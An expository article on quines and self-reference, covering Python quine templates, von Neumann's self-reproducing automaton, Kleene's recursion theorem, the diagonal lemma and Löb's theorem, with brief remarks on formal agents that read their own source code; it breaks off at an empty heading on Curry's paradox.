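# Quines and self-reference: how programs can use their own source code

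## How a program can contain its own text

A quine is a computer program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code, the finite text that determines what the program does. Programmers mostly write quines for fun and compete to make them short, but the same technique lets any program obtain its own source code and then analyse it, run it or compare it with other text. Kurt Gödel built sentences about their own provability in much the same way in 1931. More recently, theorists of rational choice have used the technique to study idealised agents that are themselves programs and that recognise copies of themselves, prove things about their own actions, or judge proposed changes to their own code.

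### The regress

Quines seem impossible at first because a program cannot store a complete copy of its own text. The copy would be part of the program, so it would have to include a copy of itself, which would have to include another, without end. A 500-character program that stored all 500 of its characters would also have no room for an instruction to print them.

Trying to write a quine by quoting its text in a print statement leads to an endless series of longer programs. In Python, `print('hello')` prints the word hello. The program `print("print('hello')")` prints that first program, but it is longer, and printing it takes a still longer program. Each program in the series prints the one before it rather than itself.

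A program can store part of its text and compute the rest, whereas the argument assumes that it must store the text exactly as it prints it. Suppose the program consists of instructions and data, and the data are a quoted copy of the instructions. The instructions print the data once without quotation marks, which produces the instructions, and once with them, which produces the data. The data don't have to contain a copy of themselves because the program can add the quotation marks when it prints.

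Everything here turns on the difference between using words and quoting them. "Paris is crowded" uses a name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" quotes the name to talk about the name. In a program, `print` without quotation marks is a command that the computer carries out, and `'print'` is five letters that it stores. An English instruction can exploit both roles:

> Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

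Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same line again. The quoted phrase is only text to be copied, but it supplies both halves of the result.

### A quine in two lines

A 2016 paper on self-reference in logic and programming, *Löb’s Theorem*, gives this quine in Python:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a string of characters under the name `T`. The outer quotation marks show where the string starts and stops and do not belong to it, and Python reads the pair `\n` as a single line break. So the value of `T` is 26 characters long and runs over two lines:

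```
T = %s
print(T %% repr(T))
```

This is almost the program. It has a hole, `%s`, where the quoted string ought to stand, and it has a doubled percent sign.

The second line of the program repairs both. Python's built-in function `repr` takes a value and returns the text that a programmer would type to get that value. Applied to `T`, it puts the quotation marks back and turns the line break into `\n` again. The result has 29 characters and is exactly what stands to the right of the equals sign in the source:

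```
'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
```

The percent sign between `T` and `repr(T)` means substitution. In the paper's example, `"foo %s bar" % "baz"` becomes `"foo baz bar"`. Python scans the string on the left, replaces `%s` with the value on the right, and reduces each `%%` to a single `%`. The sign is doubled because Python would read a single one as the start of another placeholder. Python does not scan the text it has just inserted, so the `%s` and `%%` inside the quoted copy stay unchanged. The result is the two-line program, character for character. The string has 26 characters, and subtracting 2 for `%s` and 1 for the doubled sign, then adding 29 for the quoted copy, gives 52. The source also has 52 characters, with 33 on its first line, 1 for the line break, and 18 on its second line. `print` adds a final line break, which matches a source file that ends with one.

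Python uses `T` both as a pattern to follow, to the left of the percent sign, and as text to copy, inside `repr`. The paper also has a version with no stored variable, in which a function takes a quoted copy of its own text as input. Quining means applying a piece of text to a quoted copy of itself, whether the text is a program or a sentence.

In a language without an equivalent of Python's `repr`, the programmer writes a few lines that add the quotation marks and includes those lines in the pattern. Another method, common in C, stores the instructions as a list of character codes. The program prints the list once as numbers and once as the characters they represent.

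There are easier ways to meet the definition, or appear to. In Python the empty program prints nothing and so prints its own text; *Löb's Theorem* calls this solution degenerate. An empty file entered as the world's smallest self-reproducing program won a prize for the worst abuse of the rules at a 1994 programming contest. The paper also lists `print(open(__file__, 'r').read())`, which opens the file that holds the program and prints its contents. Programmers usually call this cheating, because a quine takes no input and a file is input. The program reads its text from the disk and relies on the interpreter to keep track of where the file is. Unlike the two-line quine, it prints the wrong output if someone deletes the file or changes its text while the program is starting up.

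### Quine's sentence

Douglas Hofstadter coined the name "quine" in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Quine had looked for a sentence that refers to itself without a word like "this" while working on an objection to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". The objection is that "this sentence" refers to nothing, because replacing it with the sentence it supposedly stands for gives "'This sentence is false' is false". The outer sentence is then about the inner one, not itself, much as each of the `print` programs above prints a program other than itself.

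Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, gets round the objection with nine words: "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation". Write them down twice, with quotation marks around the first occurrence only. The resulting sentence describes a procedure, namely to take those nine words and attach them to their own quotation, and it declares the outcome false. Carry out the procedure and the outcome is the sentence one started with. A shorter wording circulates more widely:

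> "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

The quoted half corresponds to `repr(T)` in the Python program and the unquoted half to the instructions. The word "falsehood" makes the sentence paradoxical. If "an English sentence" replaces "a falsehood" in Quine's nine words, the same construction gives a sentence about itself that is true and not paradoxical.

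### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann met the regress as an engineering problem in the late 1940s, when he asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Experience with machine tools suggested that it could not, since the builder must contain a full plan of the product and the means to carry it out. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, quantifies the difficulty for a machine that fits into a rectangle of α by β squares on a grid. A description that lists the state of every square, with separators between the entries, takes up at least 2αβ + 12 squares, so it cannot fit inside the machine it describes.

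Von Neumann therefore attached the description to the outside of the machine, as a kind of tape, and divided the machine into three units. The builder, A, takes the description φ(X) of any machine X and assembles X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, turns any description into two copies. The control unit, C, runs the other two in order: B duplicates φ(X), A builds X from one of the copies, and C attaches the remaining copy to X and releases the pair. If the machine A + B + C is given its own description, φ(A + B + C), instead of another machine's, it produces a second A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached, and that pair can do the same.

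"This is not a vicious circle", von Neumann told his audience in 1949. He had specified A and B before he chose any particular X, and C in terms that suit every X, so he could choose an X that contains all three. The description doesn't need to describe itself, because B copies it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use of the tape, which A follows and B copies, as the step that avoids an infinite regress. The design was not implemented for about forty years, because one machine with its tape would have needed roughly 200,000 squares. In *von Neumann’s Self-Reproducing Machine*, Umberto Pesavento describes a simplified version that ran on a computer in 1995 and also uses the tape in these two ways.

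Von Neumann had B copy a description instead of the machine itself because a working machine reacts when something probes it. To find the state of each part, B would have to stimulate it, and the stimulus could change other parts before the copying was done. A description doesn't change when it is read. Similarly, a computer can measure, copy or search quoted text in a program without executing the commands it contains.

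*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares a one-line Python quine with von Neumann's machine. It matches the builder to the formatting expression, the copier to the marker that inserts a quoted copy, the control unit to the print command, and the description to the stored string. The match is good on the point that matters here, which is that both use one text in two ways. It is looser on the output, because von Neumann's machine produces a second working machine, while a quine produces text that somebody still has to run.

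Von Neumann also considered adding a fourth unit, D, which can be any machine. When the system starts with φ(A + B + C + D), it reproduces itself and also makes a D. Similarly, a program can build its own text by quining and then do something other than print it. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem extends this to every computation.

### Agents made of source code

A formal agent is a program or logical formula whose output counts as its action. For example, a theorist might write a program that prints either "cooperate" or "defect" and stipulate that the printed word is the agent's choice. Such an agent is a very simplified model of a person or a machine, but its code or formula specifies it completely, and one can prove what it will do.

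Suppose an agent must cooperate only with exact copies of itself. It receives the other player's source code and has to compare that text with its own. An outside party could supply the agent's own text as a second input, but then the agent's behaviour would depend on whether that party supplies the right text, which the agent's definition doesn't determine. Even the right text would describe only the program, while what acts is now the program together with its input. The theorist can fix this by quining, which means writing the input into the program as a quoted string, so that one finite text again determines everything.

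Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-contained program with full control over its own modification must be able to recover an adequate description of its own structure, and they offer a theorem stating this for finite programs. They do not claim that current language models have such a description, and they found no evidence of a complete one in the experiments they surveyed.

Proving things about formal agents requires a language that can make statements about programs and proofs. Arithmetic is enough, even though its statements are only about numbers, because numbers can encode texts. A Gödel number is a number that encodes a program, formula or proof. One simple scheme gives every character a three-digit code and joins the codes together. The two-line quine starts with T, a space, an equals sign and a space, which have the standard codes 084, 032, 061 and 032, so its Gödel number starts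 with 84032061032 and continues for another 144 digits. Under such a scheme, putting one text inside another and checking a proof both become calculations with numbers.

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under these axioms, every number has a successor, 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. The axioms also define addition and multiplication, and they allow proof by induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. This is enough to describe the run of any program step by step. If a program stops with a certain output, PA can prove that it does, because a proof can be built from the record of the run.

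□X abbreviates the arithmetical statement that X has a proof in the formal system under discussion. If the system is PA, □X means that some number encodes a PA proof whose last line is X. X and □X are different claims. X might be "this agent cooperates", which is about an action, whereas □X is about the existence of a proof and refers to X by its Gödel number. This is again the difference between using a statement and quoting it. *Löb's Theorem* compares the box to a Python function that takes a quoted statement as its input.

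A system is sound if everything it proves is true, so in a sound system X holds whenever □X does. *Löb's Theorem* and some other works use "sound" for a weaker property, that the system never proves a contradiction, which logicians more often call consistency. The difference matters for an agent that acts on proofs, because a consistent but unsound system can prove that a program will stop when it actually runs forever. An agent that relied on that proof could wait forever for the program's answer.

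## The recursion theorem: using one's own code in any computation

A quine builds its own text and then prints it. The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, implies that a program can use its own text in any other computation instead. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) discusses eighteen results in which the theorem is important, although Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short note on another subject. Many logicians call it the second recursion theorem because Kleene's 1952 textbook contains another one, about functions defined by recursion.

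### Kleene's theorem and its proof

Write φ_p(x) for the output of program p on input x. If p runs forever on x, then φ_p(x) has no value, and an equation between two such expressions means that both have the same value or that neither has one. Kleene's theorem is that for every program p with two inputs there is a program e with one input such that, for every x,

> φ_e(x) = φ_p(e, x)

The first input of p is the text of a program and the second is ordinary data. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) describes p as a "blueprint" for what a program does with its own code. For example, let p output 1 if its two inputs are the same text and 0 if they differ. Then e outputs 1 when its input is e's own text and 0 otherwise, without being given a second copy of e for the comparison. If p returns its first input, e outputs its own text, so it is a quine except that it accepts an input and ignores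 it.

The proof needs one tool, a function s that fixes the first input of a program. Suppose a Python program p starts by reading two inputs:

```
y = input()
x = input()
print(y + x)
```

Then s(p, 'ab') is the text of a program with one input, in which the value 'ab' replaces the first request:

```
y = 'ab'
x = input()
print(y + x)
```

In general, φ_s(p,y)(x) = φ_p(y, x). The function s edits text without running anything. Kleene proved that a computer can do this editing for any number of inputs. Logicians call his result the s-m-n theorem, after his symbol for the function, where m is the number of fixed inputs and n is the number left open.

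Now take any p. The proof of the recursion theorem has five lines:

1. Write a program q such that φ_q(y, x) = φ_p(s(y, y), x).
2. Let e = s(q, q).
3. Then φ_e(x) = φ_q(q, x), because e is q with its first input fixed as q.
4. By line 1, with q in place of y, φ_q(q, x) = φ_p(s(q, q), x).
5. Since s(q, q) is e, it follows that φ_e(x) = φ_p(e, x).

Line 1 involves no self-reference, because a programmer who has p and s can write q directly: it takes y and x, computes s(y, y), and passes the result to p together with x. The quining step is s(y, y), which inserts a quoted copy of the program text y into y itself. Line 2 applies this step to q, the program that contains it.

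Readers have long found the proof "too short and tricky", according to Moschovakis. When some of his students asked Kleene how he had found it, he replied, perhaps not seriously, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. The online tutorial *Self Aware Programs* builds up to the proof from an obvious attempt that fails, which is to find a text e satisfying e = s(p, e). Such a text would prove the theorem at once, because e would be p with e written in as the first input. But s(p, e) contains a quoted copy of e along with the rest of p, so it is longer than e, and the earlier regress returns.

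The tutorial solves this by passing p a text computed from y instead of y itself. Let q be a program with φ_q(y, x) = φ_p(g(y), x) for some function g. The equation to solve is now g(y) = s(q, y), and we can choose both g and y. Choosing g(y) = s(y, y) and then y = q turns both sides into s(q, q). The text that p receives is longer than anything stored inside e, which is possible because e computes it while running.

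This construction does not need a powerful language. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, writes out Kleene's proof as program text in a language with no tests or loops, which can only assign values to variables, take lists apart and put them together. Any language that can edit text to this extent can build e from p, although p itself may need a much stronger language.

### A machine in three parts

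Computer science courses usually teach the theorem with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules, and its description is that table written out as symbols. Sipser's MIT lecture *Recursion Theorem and Logic* starts with a two-part machine that leaves its own description on the tape. The first part, A, writes the description of the second part, B. Then B reads the text on the tape, works out the description of a machine that writes exactly that text, and joins this description to the text. Since the text is B's description, the machine that writes it is A, and the tape ends up with the description of both parts.

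B computes A's description from what is on the tape. B cannot store that description, because A already contains B's whole description and more, so A is bigger than B. B's rules apply to any text, so one can write B first without knowing A, and then write A. A student in the lecture pointed out that many different machines write the same text, so B might reconstruct the wrong one. Sipser answers by defining A as the particular machine that B's method produces.

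The full theorem needs a third part for the task that p describes. Call the three parts the writer, the rebuilder and the task. *A machine that prints its own description*, a page of course notes, lists what is on the tape at each stage if the input is w:

- At the start, the tape holds w.
- The writer puts the description of the rebuilder and the task in front of w.
- The rebuilder replaces that description with one of all three parts, and leaves w in place.
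- The task then runs on the full description and w.

These parts correspond to the lines of Kleene's proof and to the two-line Python quine, which stores a pattern `T` and prints `T % repr(T)`.

| In the proof | In the two-line quine | In the Turing machine |
|---|---|---|
| q, a program with its first input open | the string `T`, with the hole `%s` | the rebuilder and the task |
| s(y, y), which writes a text into itself | `T % repr(T)` | the work of the rebuilder |
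| p, which uses the result | `print` | the task |
| e = s(q, q) | the whole program | all three parts |

Sipser compares the theorem to a compiler, which translates convenient instructions into ones a machine can carry out. Here the convenient instruction is "obtain your own description", which a programmer may use anywhere in a program and the construction replaces with ordinary steps. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, warns against taking the shorthand literally. No Turing machine starts with its own description on the tape, so a machine built this way must first compute it.

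### The same behaviour with different text

The logician Hartley Rogers gave the theorem another form. Let f be any computable function that turns every program text into a program text. Then there is a program e such that

> φ_e = φ_f(e)

In other words, on every input, e and f(e) either give the same output or both run forever. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) sums this up by saying that every computable transformation of program text has a "semantic fixed point". A fixed point is something a transformation leaves unchanged, and "semantic" means that only the program's behaviour has to stay the same.

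The two texts can differ, and often must. If f adds a comment at the top of a program, it changes every program's text without changing what the program does. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) uses the function f(n) = n + 1, with programs encoded as numbers. No number equals its own successor, but for some e the programs numbered e and e + 1 compute the same thing.

Rogers's version follows from Kleene's. Kleene's theorem gives a program e that, on input x, obtains its own text, applies f to it, and runs the resulting program on x, so e does whatever f(e) does. To derive Kleene's version from Rogers's, Fenner takes the transformation that sends a text y to s(p, y). Its fixed point e behaves like s(p, e), even though no text e equals s(p, e). Since s(p, e) is p with e as its first input, e is the program Kleene's theorem requires.

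Fenner calls the two theorems equivalent and notes that some authors confuse them. For ordinary programming languages, each implies the other. In a 2009 thesis, Samuel Moelius compared what the different formulations imply. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* reports that he found Kleene's to be the more natural and general.

A fixed point may also be useless, because the theorem guarantees that it exists but not that it ever halts. Suppose f turns a program into one that runs the original and adds 1 to its output. A fixed point e must satisfy φ_e(x) = φ_e(x) + 1. No number equals itself plus 1, so e never produces an output. In the construction, e runs f(e), which runs e again, and so on without end.

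The difference between Kleene's and Rogers's versions matters for programs that recognise copies of themselves by comparing text. Kleene's version gives a program e that can use its own exact text. Rogers's version only gives two programs, e and f(e), that behave the same way. If e is an agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, it would defect against f(e) even if f had changed only a single space.

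### A template for Python

Kleene's construction produces long programs. When Jones wrote out e in full, it contained the body of p twice, once as instructions and once inside the quoted copy of q. The two-line quine has the same layout. A shorter design uses Python's `exec` command, which runs a string as if it were part of the program:

```
s = 'me = "s = %r; exec(s)" % s; print(me)'; exec(s)
```

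Here `s` is a variable that holds a string, and has nothing to do with the function s in the proof. The program has two commands. The first stores the string, and the second runs it. The string itself contains two further commands:

```
me = "s = %r; exec(s)" % s; print(me)
```

The first of these fills in the short pattern `s = %r; exec(s)`. The placeholder `%r` inserts the quoted form of a value, as `%s` and `repr` would together. Here the value is `s`, the whole stored string, so the result is `s = `, then the string in quotation marks, then `; exec(s)`. This is the complete program, and Python stores it under the name `me`. No percent sign needs doubling this time, because the pattern contains only the frame of the program.

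Any computation can now replace `print(me)`. With `print(len(me))` the program prints 57, its own length. The following version reads a line of text and prints `True` if that line is the program itself, and `False` otherwise:

```
s = 'me = "s = %r; exec(s)" % s; print(input() == me)'; exec(s)
```

The programmer has to write the stored string exactly as Python would quote it. If the new computation contains an apostrophe, for instance, Python puts a backslash before it when filling in `%r`, so the source must have the backslash too. Otherwise `me` would hold a program that does the same thing but has different text.

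The template is short because `exec` lets the quoted copy serve as the instructions as well. The part outside the quotation marks shrinks to a fixed frame, and the body appears once. Compare a program that stores its body twice:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(me)'
me = s % s
print(me)
```

This program has 57 characters, while the `exec` version has 52, the same as the two-line quine. For a computation of n characters, the `exec` version needs 43 + n characters and this program needs 39 + 2n, apart from a few extra characters for quoting line breaks and similar symbols. A computation of 1,000 characters gives programs of about 1,043 and 2,039 characters.

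In *Algebra of Self-Expression*, Moss (2023) quotes a Python program of the same type he found online, which uses `eval` instead of `exec`. The output of the version he gives differs from its source by two spaces, so it is not quite a quine, because Python's `print` command puts a space between items.

### Programs that contain each other's code

Two programs can each use the other's source code as well as their own. Programs A and B cannot simply quote each other, because each would have to be longer than the other. Storing a short fingerprint instead of the full text doesn't help. In *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, Imamura (2026) studies computers that check which software the other is running before they exchange confidential data. Each program needs the correct fingerprint of the other's code. Writing A's fingerprint into B changes B's fingerprint,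 so the programmer has to update B's fingerprint in A, which changes A's fingerprint, and so on.

The logician Raymond Smullyan proved that a solution always exists, for any number of programs. Imamura derives it from Kleene's theorem by treating the group as one program with a numbered switch. For two programs, write a program r with three inputs: a text c, a number i and data x. It computes s(c, 1) and s(c, 2), and then carries out the first program's task if i is 1 and the second program's task if i is 2, with both computed texts and x at its disposal. By the recursion theorem there is a program e such that

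> φ_e(i, x) = φ_r(e, i, x)

Let a = s(e, 1) and b = s(e, 2). When a runs, it does what r does with text e and number 1, so it computes s(e, 1) and s(e, 2), which are a and b. Program b does the same with number 2. Using self-reference once is therefore enough for each program to reconstruct both texts.

The `exec` template can do this with one more variable:

```
i = 0; s = 'you = "i = %r; s = %r; exec(s)" % (1 - i, s); print(you)'; exec(s)
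```

This program prints a program that is identical except that it starts with `i = 1`, and that second program prints the first. Each has the other's full text in the variable `you` and can obtain its own by using `i` in place of `1 - i`. Both programs contain the same stored string, so it can include a different task for each value of `i`.

Imamura automated the method for larger groups. His tool takes programs in which names stand in for the other programs' texts, and packs them all into one block of data. Each finished program contains that block, its own name, its own task, and a function that rebuilds any program in the group from the block. In one test, two programs totaling 0.9 kilobytes of source grew to 3.4 kilobytes each. Rebuilding the other program's text and computing its fingerprint took less than a tenth of a second. It took about seven seconds when the program had to build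 a complete software image from the text and fingerprint that instead.

The drawback of this arrangement is that changing one program changes the shared block, and therefore the text of every program in the group. To limit this, Imamura proposes using the construction only where references are circular. If B refers to A but A does not refer to B, then B can quote A.

### Moss's classification of quines

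Programmers have written quines in many languages, and most of these quines look like variations on one idea. To try to prove something like this, Moss defined two very small formal languages and worked out every quine in them.

The first language has two basic programs, the empty program and one that Moss calls diag. Given a text x, diag produces a program that first writes x and then runs x. New programs are made by running one program after another, or by applying one program u to another program v, which means running u with v as its input. The result is written u(v). A few equations specify how the language works. A program is a quine if it produces itself when its input is empty, and Moss proved that the language has exactly two quines, the empty program and diag(diag).

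The main step of the proof is counting how often diag occurs. Moss first shows that a non-empty quine must have the form diag(u) for some non-empty program u in simplest form. Running diag(u) on an empty input writes u and then runs u on it, which gives u(u). For diag(u) to be a quine, simplifying u(u) must therefore give diag(u). Suppose diag occurs n times in u. It then occurs n + 1 times in diag(u) and 2n times in u(u), and under Moss's equations simplifying u(u) never lowers the count. So n + 1 is at least 2n, and n is at most 1. The only program that qualifies is diag itself, so the quine is diag(diag), which applies the quining step to its own text.

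In this language, no two different programs produce each other, and there are no cycles of three or more programs. Moss's second language adds a program called write, which turns a text into a program that writes that text without also running it. This language has exactly two pairs of programs that produce each other, one of which Moss's student Austin Slattery found in 2022, and it has cycles of every length. It still has only one non-empty quine. If write replaces diag, only the empty quine is left.

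Moss's theorems cover only programs built from diag and write by two fixed operations, and one can translate these into a real language in many ways. The theorems therefore explain less than Moss suggests when he introduces the result as the reason quines in any language are "pretty much the same". An exercise in the course text *The Recursion Theorem* asks for infinitely many quines that all behave differently. Each prints its own text on an empty input and, on any other input, prints a number of 1s unique to that program. Moss also notes that the Python quines he found online work by substituting text into a pattern, and he leaves classifying them to others. The two-line quine and the `exec` template are both of this type.

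### Quining or receiving one's own code

A program can also get its own text from outside. The web page *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot with a transparent front standing between a mirror and a board. The robot sees its own mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board. The copy is outside the robot, so there is no regress. Programs usually have no equivalent of the mirror, and the page suggests that they use a method like the self-replication of single-celled organisms. A few languages do provide an equivalent. In GW-BASIC, an old version of Basic, the command `List` displays the current program, so the one-line program `10 List` prints itself.

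Game theorists who study program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' source code before it acts, usually assume that each program can also read its own code. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, for example, Oesterheld (2022) gives every program its own code along with its opponent's. He notes that all his results also hold if programs receive only the opponent's code, provided the players write them as quines. This is Kleene's theorem with the opponent's code as x. A player who would have submitted p, which expects its own code as first input, submits e instead.

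The exchange is safe if the rules of the game guarantee that p always receives the right text, only the programs' choices affect the payoffs, and the exchange applies to every player. The last condition matters because the texts of p and e differ. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate if both players submit e, or if both submit p under rules that supply the code. If one submits e and the other submits p, the comparison fails and both defect. The exchange also affects opponents who run the program. They can run e on any input they choose and see what it does, but to run p they must also supply its own text, and with the wrong text it may act differently.

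The two methods can also differ in running time. Jones experimented with a simple language whose programs are strings of two symbols, using Moss's variant of Kleene's construction. Even for a small p, the finished program took 20,000 to 40,000 steps to build its own text before reading its input, and it builds the text even if p ignores it. Kleene's original construction took about twice as long.

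Running time can grow much faster if the program also runs its own text. In 1989 Jones and three colleagues used the theorem to compute factorials, with a program that ran its own code on n − 1 and multiplied the result by n. Each run took place inside an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the interpreters were nested n levels deep, so the time needed grew exponentially with n. They then added two features to the language: a symbol whose value is the text of the running program, and a command that lets the existing interpreter run a text directly. The time now grew only in proportion to n, but every program in the language had to run under an interpreter, which slowed them all down.

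## Sentences that refer to themselves, and Löb's theorem

Kleene's construction has a counterpart in logic, the diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Gödel needed only one case of the lemma in 1931. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025) credits the general version to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who published it in 1934.

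Logicians write ¬A for "not A", A → B for "if A, then B", and A ↔ B for "A and B imply each other". They count A → B as true whenever A is false. ⌜A⌝ stands for the Gödel number of A.

### The diagonal lemma

The proof is shortest in a language that has quotation marks. Halbach (2023), in *Diagonalization*, defines a function dia that takes a text and replaces the letter v in it with a quoted copy of the whole text. Applied to the text P(v), for example, dia gives P('P(v)'). To get a sentence that ascribes the property P to itself, apply dia to the text P(dia(v)):

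> P(dia('P(dia(v))'))

The part inside the outer brackets describes the text produced by replacing v in P(dia(v)) with a quoted copy of that formula. That text is the displayed sentence, so the sentence means that it has the property P. The two-line quine works the same way.

Arithmetic has no quotation marks and no command for substitution. It has only numbers, addition, multiplication, and logical words such as "not" and "there is". O'Connor (2019), in *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?*, explains how to make do with these. He encodes two numbers as one with a formula of Georg Cantor's:

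> pair(x, y) = (x + y + 1)(x + y)/2 + y

For example, pair(2, 3) is 18, and no other pair gives 18. Nested pairs can encode formulas. O'Connor encodes the symbol 0 as pair(0, 0), which is 0, and an equation as pair(4, pair(left side, right side)). The formula 0 = 0 is then pair(4, 0), or 10. The three-digit codes described earlier would work too, but pairs are easier to define in arithmetic.

Substitution takes many steps, and a formula has to describe all of them at once. It can do this by stating that there is a list of numbers that records every step correctly. Gödel found a way to store a list of any length in two numbers, x and y. The entries are the remainders when x is divided by 1 + y, 1 + 2y, 1 + 3y and so on. If x is 7 and y is 2, the divisors are 3, 5 and 7, and the list is 1, 2, 0. "There is a list" therefore becomes "there are numbers x and y", which arithmetic can express.

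Now let d(n) be the Gödel number of the sentence one gets by taking the formula with number n and writing n into its open place. The formula "y is even", for instance, has the open place y. The lemma follows in four steps:

1. Take any formula P(y), and let θ(y) be the formula P(d(y)).
2. Let n be the Gödel number of θ, and let φ be θ(n), which is the sentence P(d(n)).
3. By definition, d(n) is the Gödel number of θ(n), so d(n) = ⌜φ⌝.
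4. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves φ ↔ P(⌜φ⌝).

This is Kleene's proof again, with d(y) in place of s(y, y), θ in place of q, and φ in place of e. The sentence φ contains n, from which d computes φ's Gödel number, but it does not contain the Gödel number itself. So φ and P(⌜φ⌝) are different sentences that PA proves equivalent.

### Four cases

The lemma works for any property that arithmetic can express, and the outcome depends on the property.

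| Sentence | Informal meaning | Equivalence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | I am not true | S ↔ ¬True(⌜S⌝) | Contradiction, so arithmetic has no formula True |
| Gödel | I am not provable | G ↔ ¬□G | Undecidable |
| Henkin | I am provable | H ↔ □H | Provable |
| Löb | If I am provable, then X | L ↔ (□L → X) | Provable exactly when X is |

To formalize the liar, suppose arithmetic has a formula True(y) that picks out the Gödel numbers of true sentences, so that True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S with S ↔ ¬True(⌜S⌝). But True(⌜S⌝) ↔ S, so S ↔ ¬S, a contradiction. Therefore no such formula exists, which means arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The logician Alfred Tarski published this theorem in the 1930s.

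The liar paradox arises from the assumption about truth, though Halbach observes that newcomers usually blame the self-reference. Plenty of self-referential sentences are harmless, such as his example of one that correctly counts its own occurrences of the letter c. The lemma also produces self-reference from axioms that nobody seriously doubts.

Provability is different because arithmetic can express it, with □. Suppose PA proves G. Then PA can verify that proof, so it proves □G. But it also proves ¬□G, which follows from G, so PA is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove G, G is true. If PA is also sound, it does not prove the false sentence ¬G either, so G is undecidable in PA. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

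In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. The equivalence alone doesn't settle this, because H could be true and provable or false and unprovable. A year later Georg Kreisel found that the answer depends on how one expresses provability (Bailitis, 2024, *Löb's Theorem in Coq*). Suppose one replaces "A has a proof" with "A has a proof and A is not the sentence 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, both descriptions fit exactly the same sentences. Under the second, however, PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable". Since PA also proves that 0 = 1 is false, it proves that 0 = 1 is equivalent to its own "provability". So 0 = 1 is a Henkin sentence that PA refutes.

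In 1955, Martin Löb answered the question for the ordinary notion of provability. He showed that PA proves H and every other sentence A for which it proves □A → A.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X. So PA proves □X → X only when it also proves X. This is surprising because □X → X seems to be a modest claim. It means that if X has a proof in PA, then X is true, and this holds for every X if PA is sound.

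The proof uses three rules for □:

- **Rule 1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **Rule 2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **Rule 3.** PA proves □A → □□A.

Rule 1 holds because PA can check any written proof. Rule 2 holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B. Rule 3 is rule 1 stated inside PA, which proves that any sentence with a proof can be proved to have one. None of the rules gives A → □A, which would mean that every true sentence has a proof. The Gödel sentence is a counterexample, since it is true but has no proof in PA.

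Suppose that PA proves □X → X. Each of the following lines is then also something that PA proves:

1. L ↔ (□L → X), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → X)), from line 1 by rule 1.
3. □L → □(□L → X), from line 2 by rule 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □X), from line 3 by rule 2.
5. □L → □□L, by rule 3.
6. □L → □X, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → X, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, from line 8 by rule 1.
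10. X, from lines 7 and 9.

Without using the supposition, the first six lines show that any proof of L can be turned into a proof of X, whatever X is. The converse also holds, because X implies □L → X and therefore implies L. So □L and □X are equivalent, and L is equivalent to □X → X. By Löb's theorem, L is provable exactly when X is.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Since PA proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, and so by the theorem it proves H. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also follows. Let X be 0 = 1. Then □X → X means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, or equivalently that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

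Löb's theorem does not mean that PA proves the conditional (□X → X) → X, though it is easy to misread it that way. Suppose the conditional were true, and let X be 2 = 1. A consistent PA has no proof of 2 = 1, so □X → X is true, and 2 = 1 would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a mistake of this kind as a puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. The conditional seems to follow from the deduction theorem, which allows a logician to assume A, derive B, and conclude A → B.

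The error is in line 9. Rule 1 applies only to what PA proves without extra assumptions, a restriction that Andrew Critch spells out in *Löb's Lemma*, a simpler presentation of the proof. If □X → X is just an assumption, line 8 gives L only under that assumption, and it doesn't follow that PA alone can prove L. PA does prove □(□X → X) → □X, with a box around each part.

Löb's theorem matters for formal agents because it can turn a proof of "if this statement is provable, it is true" into a proof of the statement itself. This is why FairBot, a program that cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates with a copy of itself. The theorem can also produce spurious proofs about actions that an agent does not take, and it prevents an agent from proving in general that its own proofs, or those of a successor, are reliable.

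### Curry's paradox

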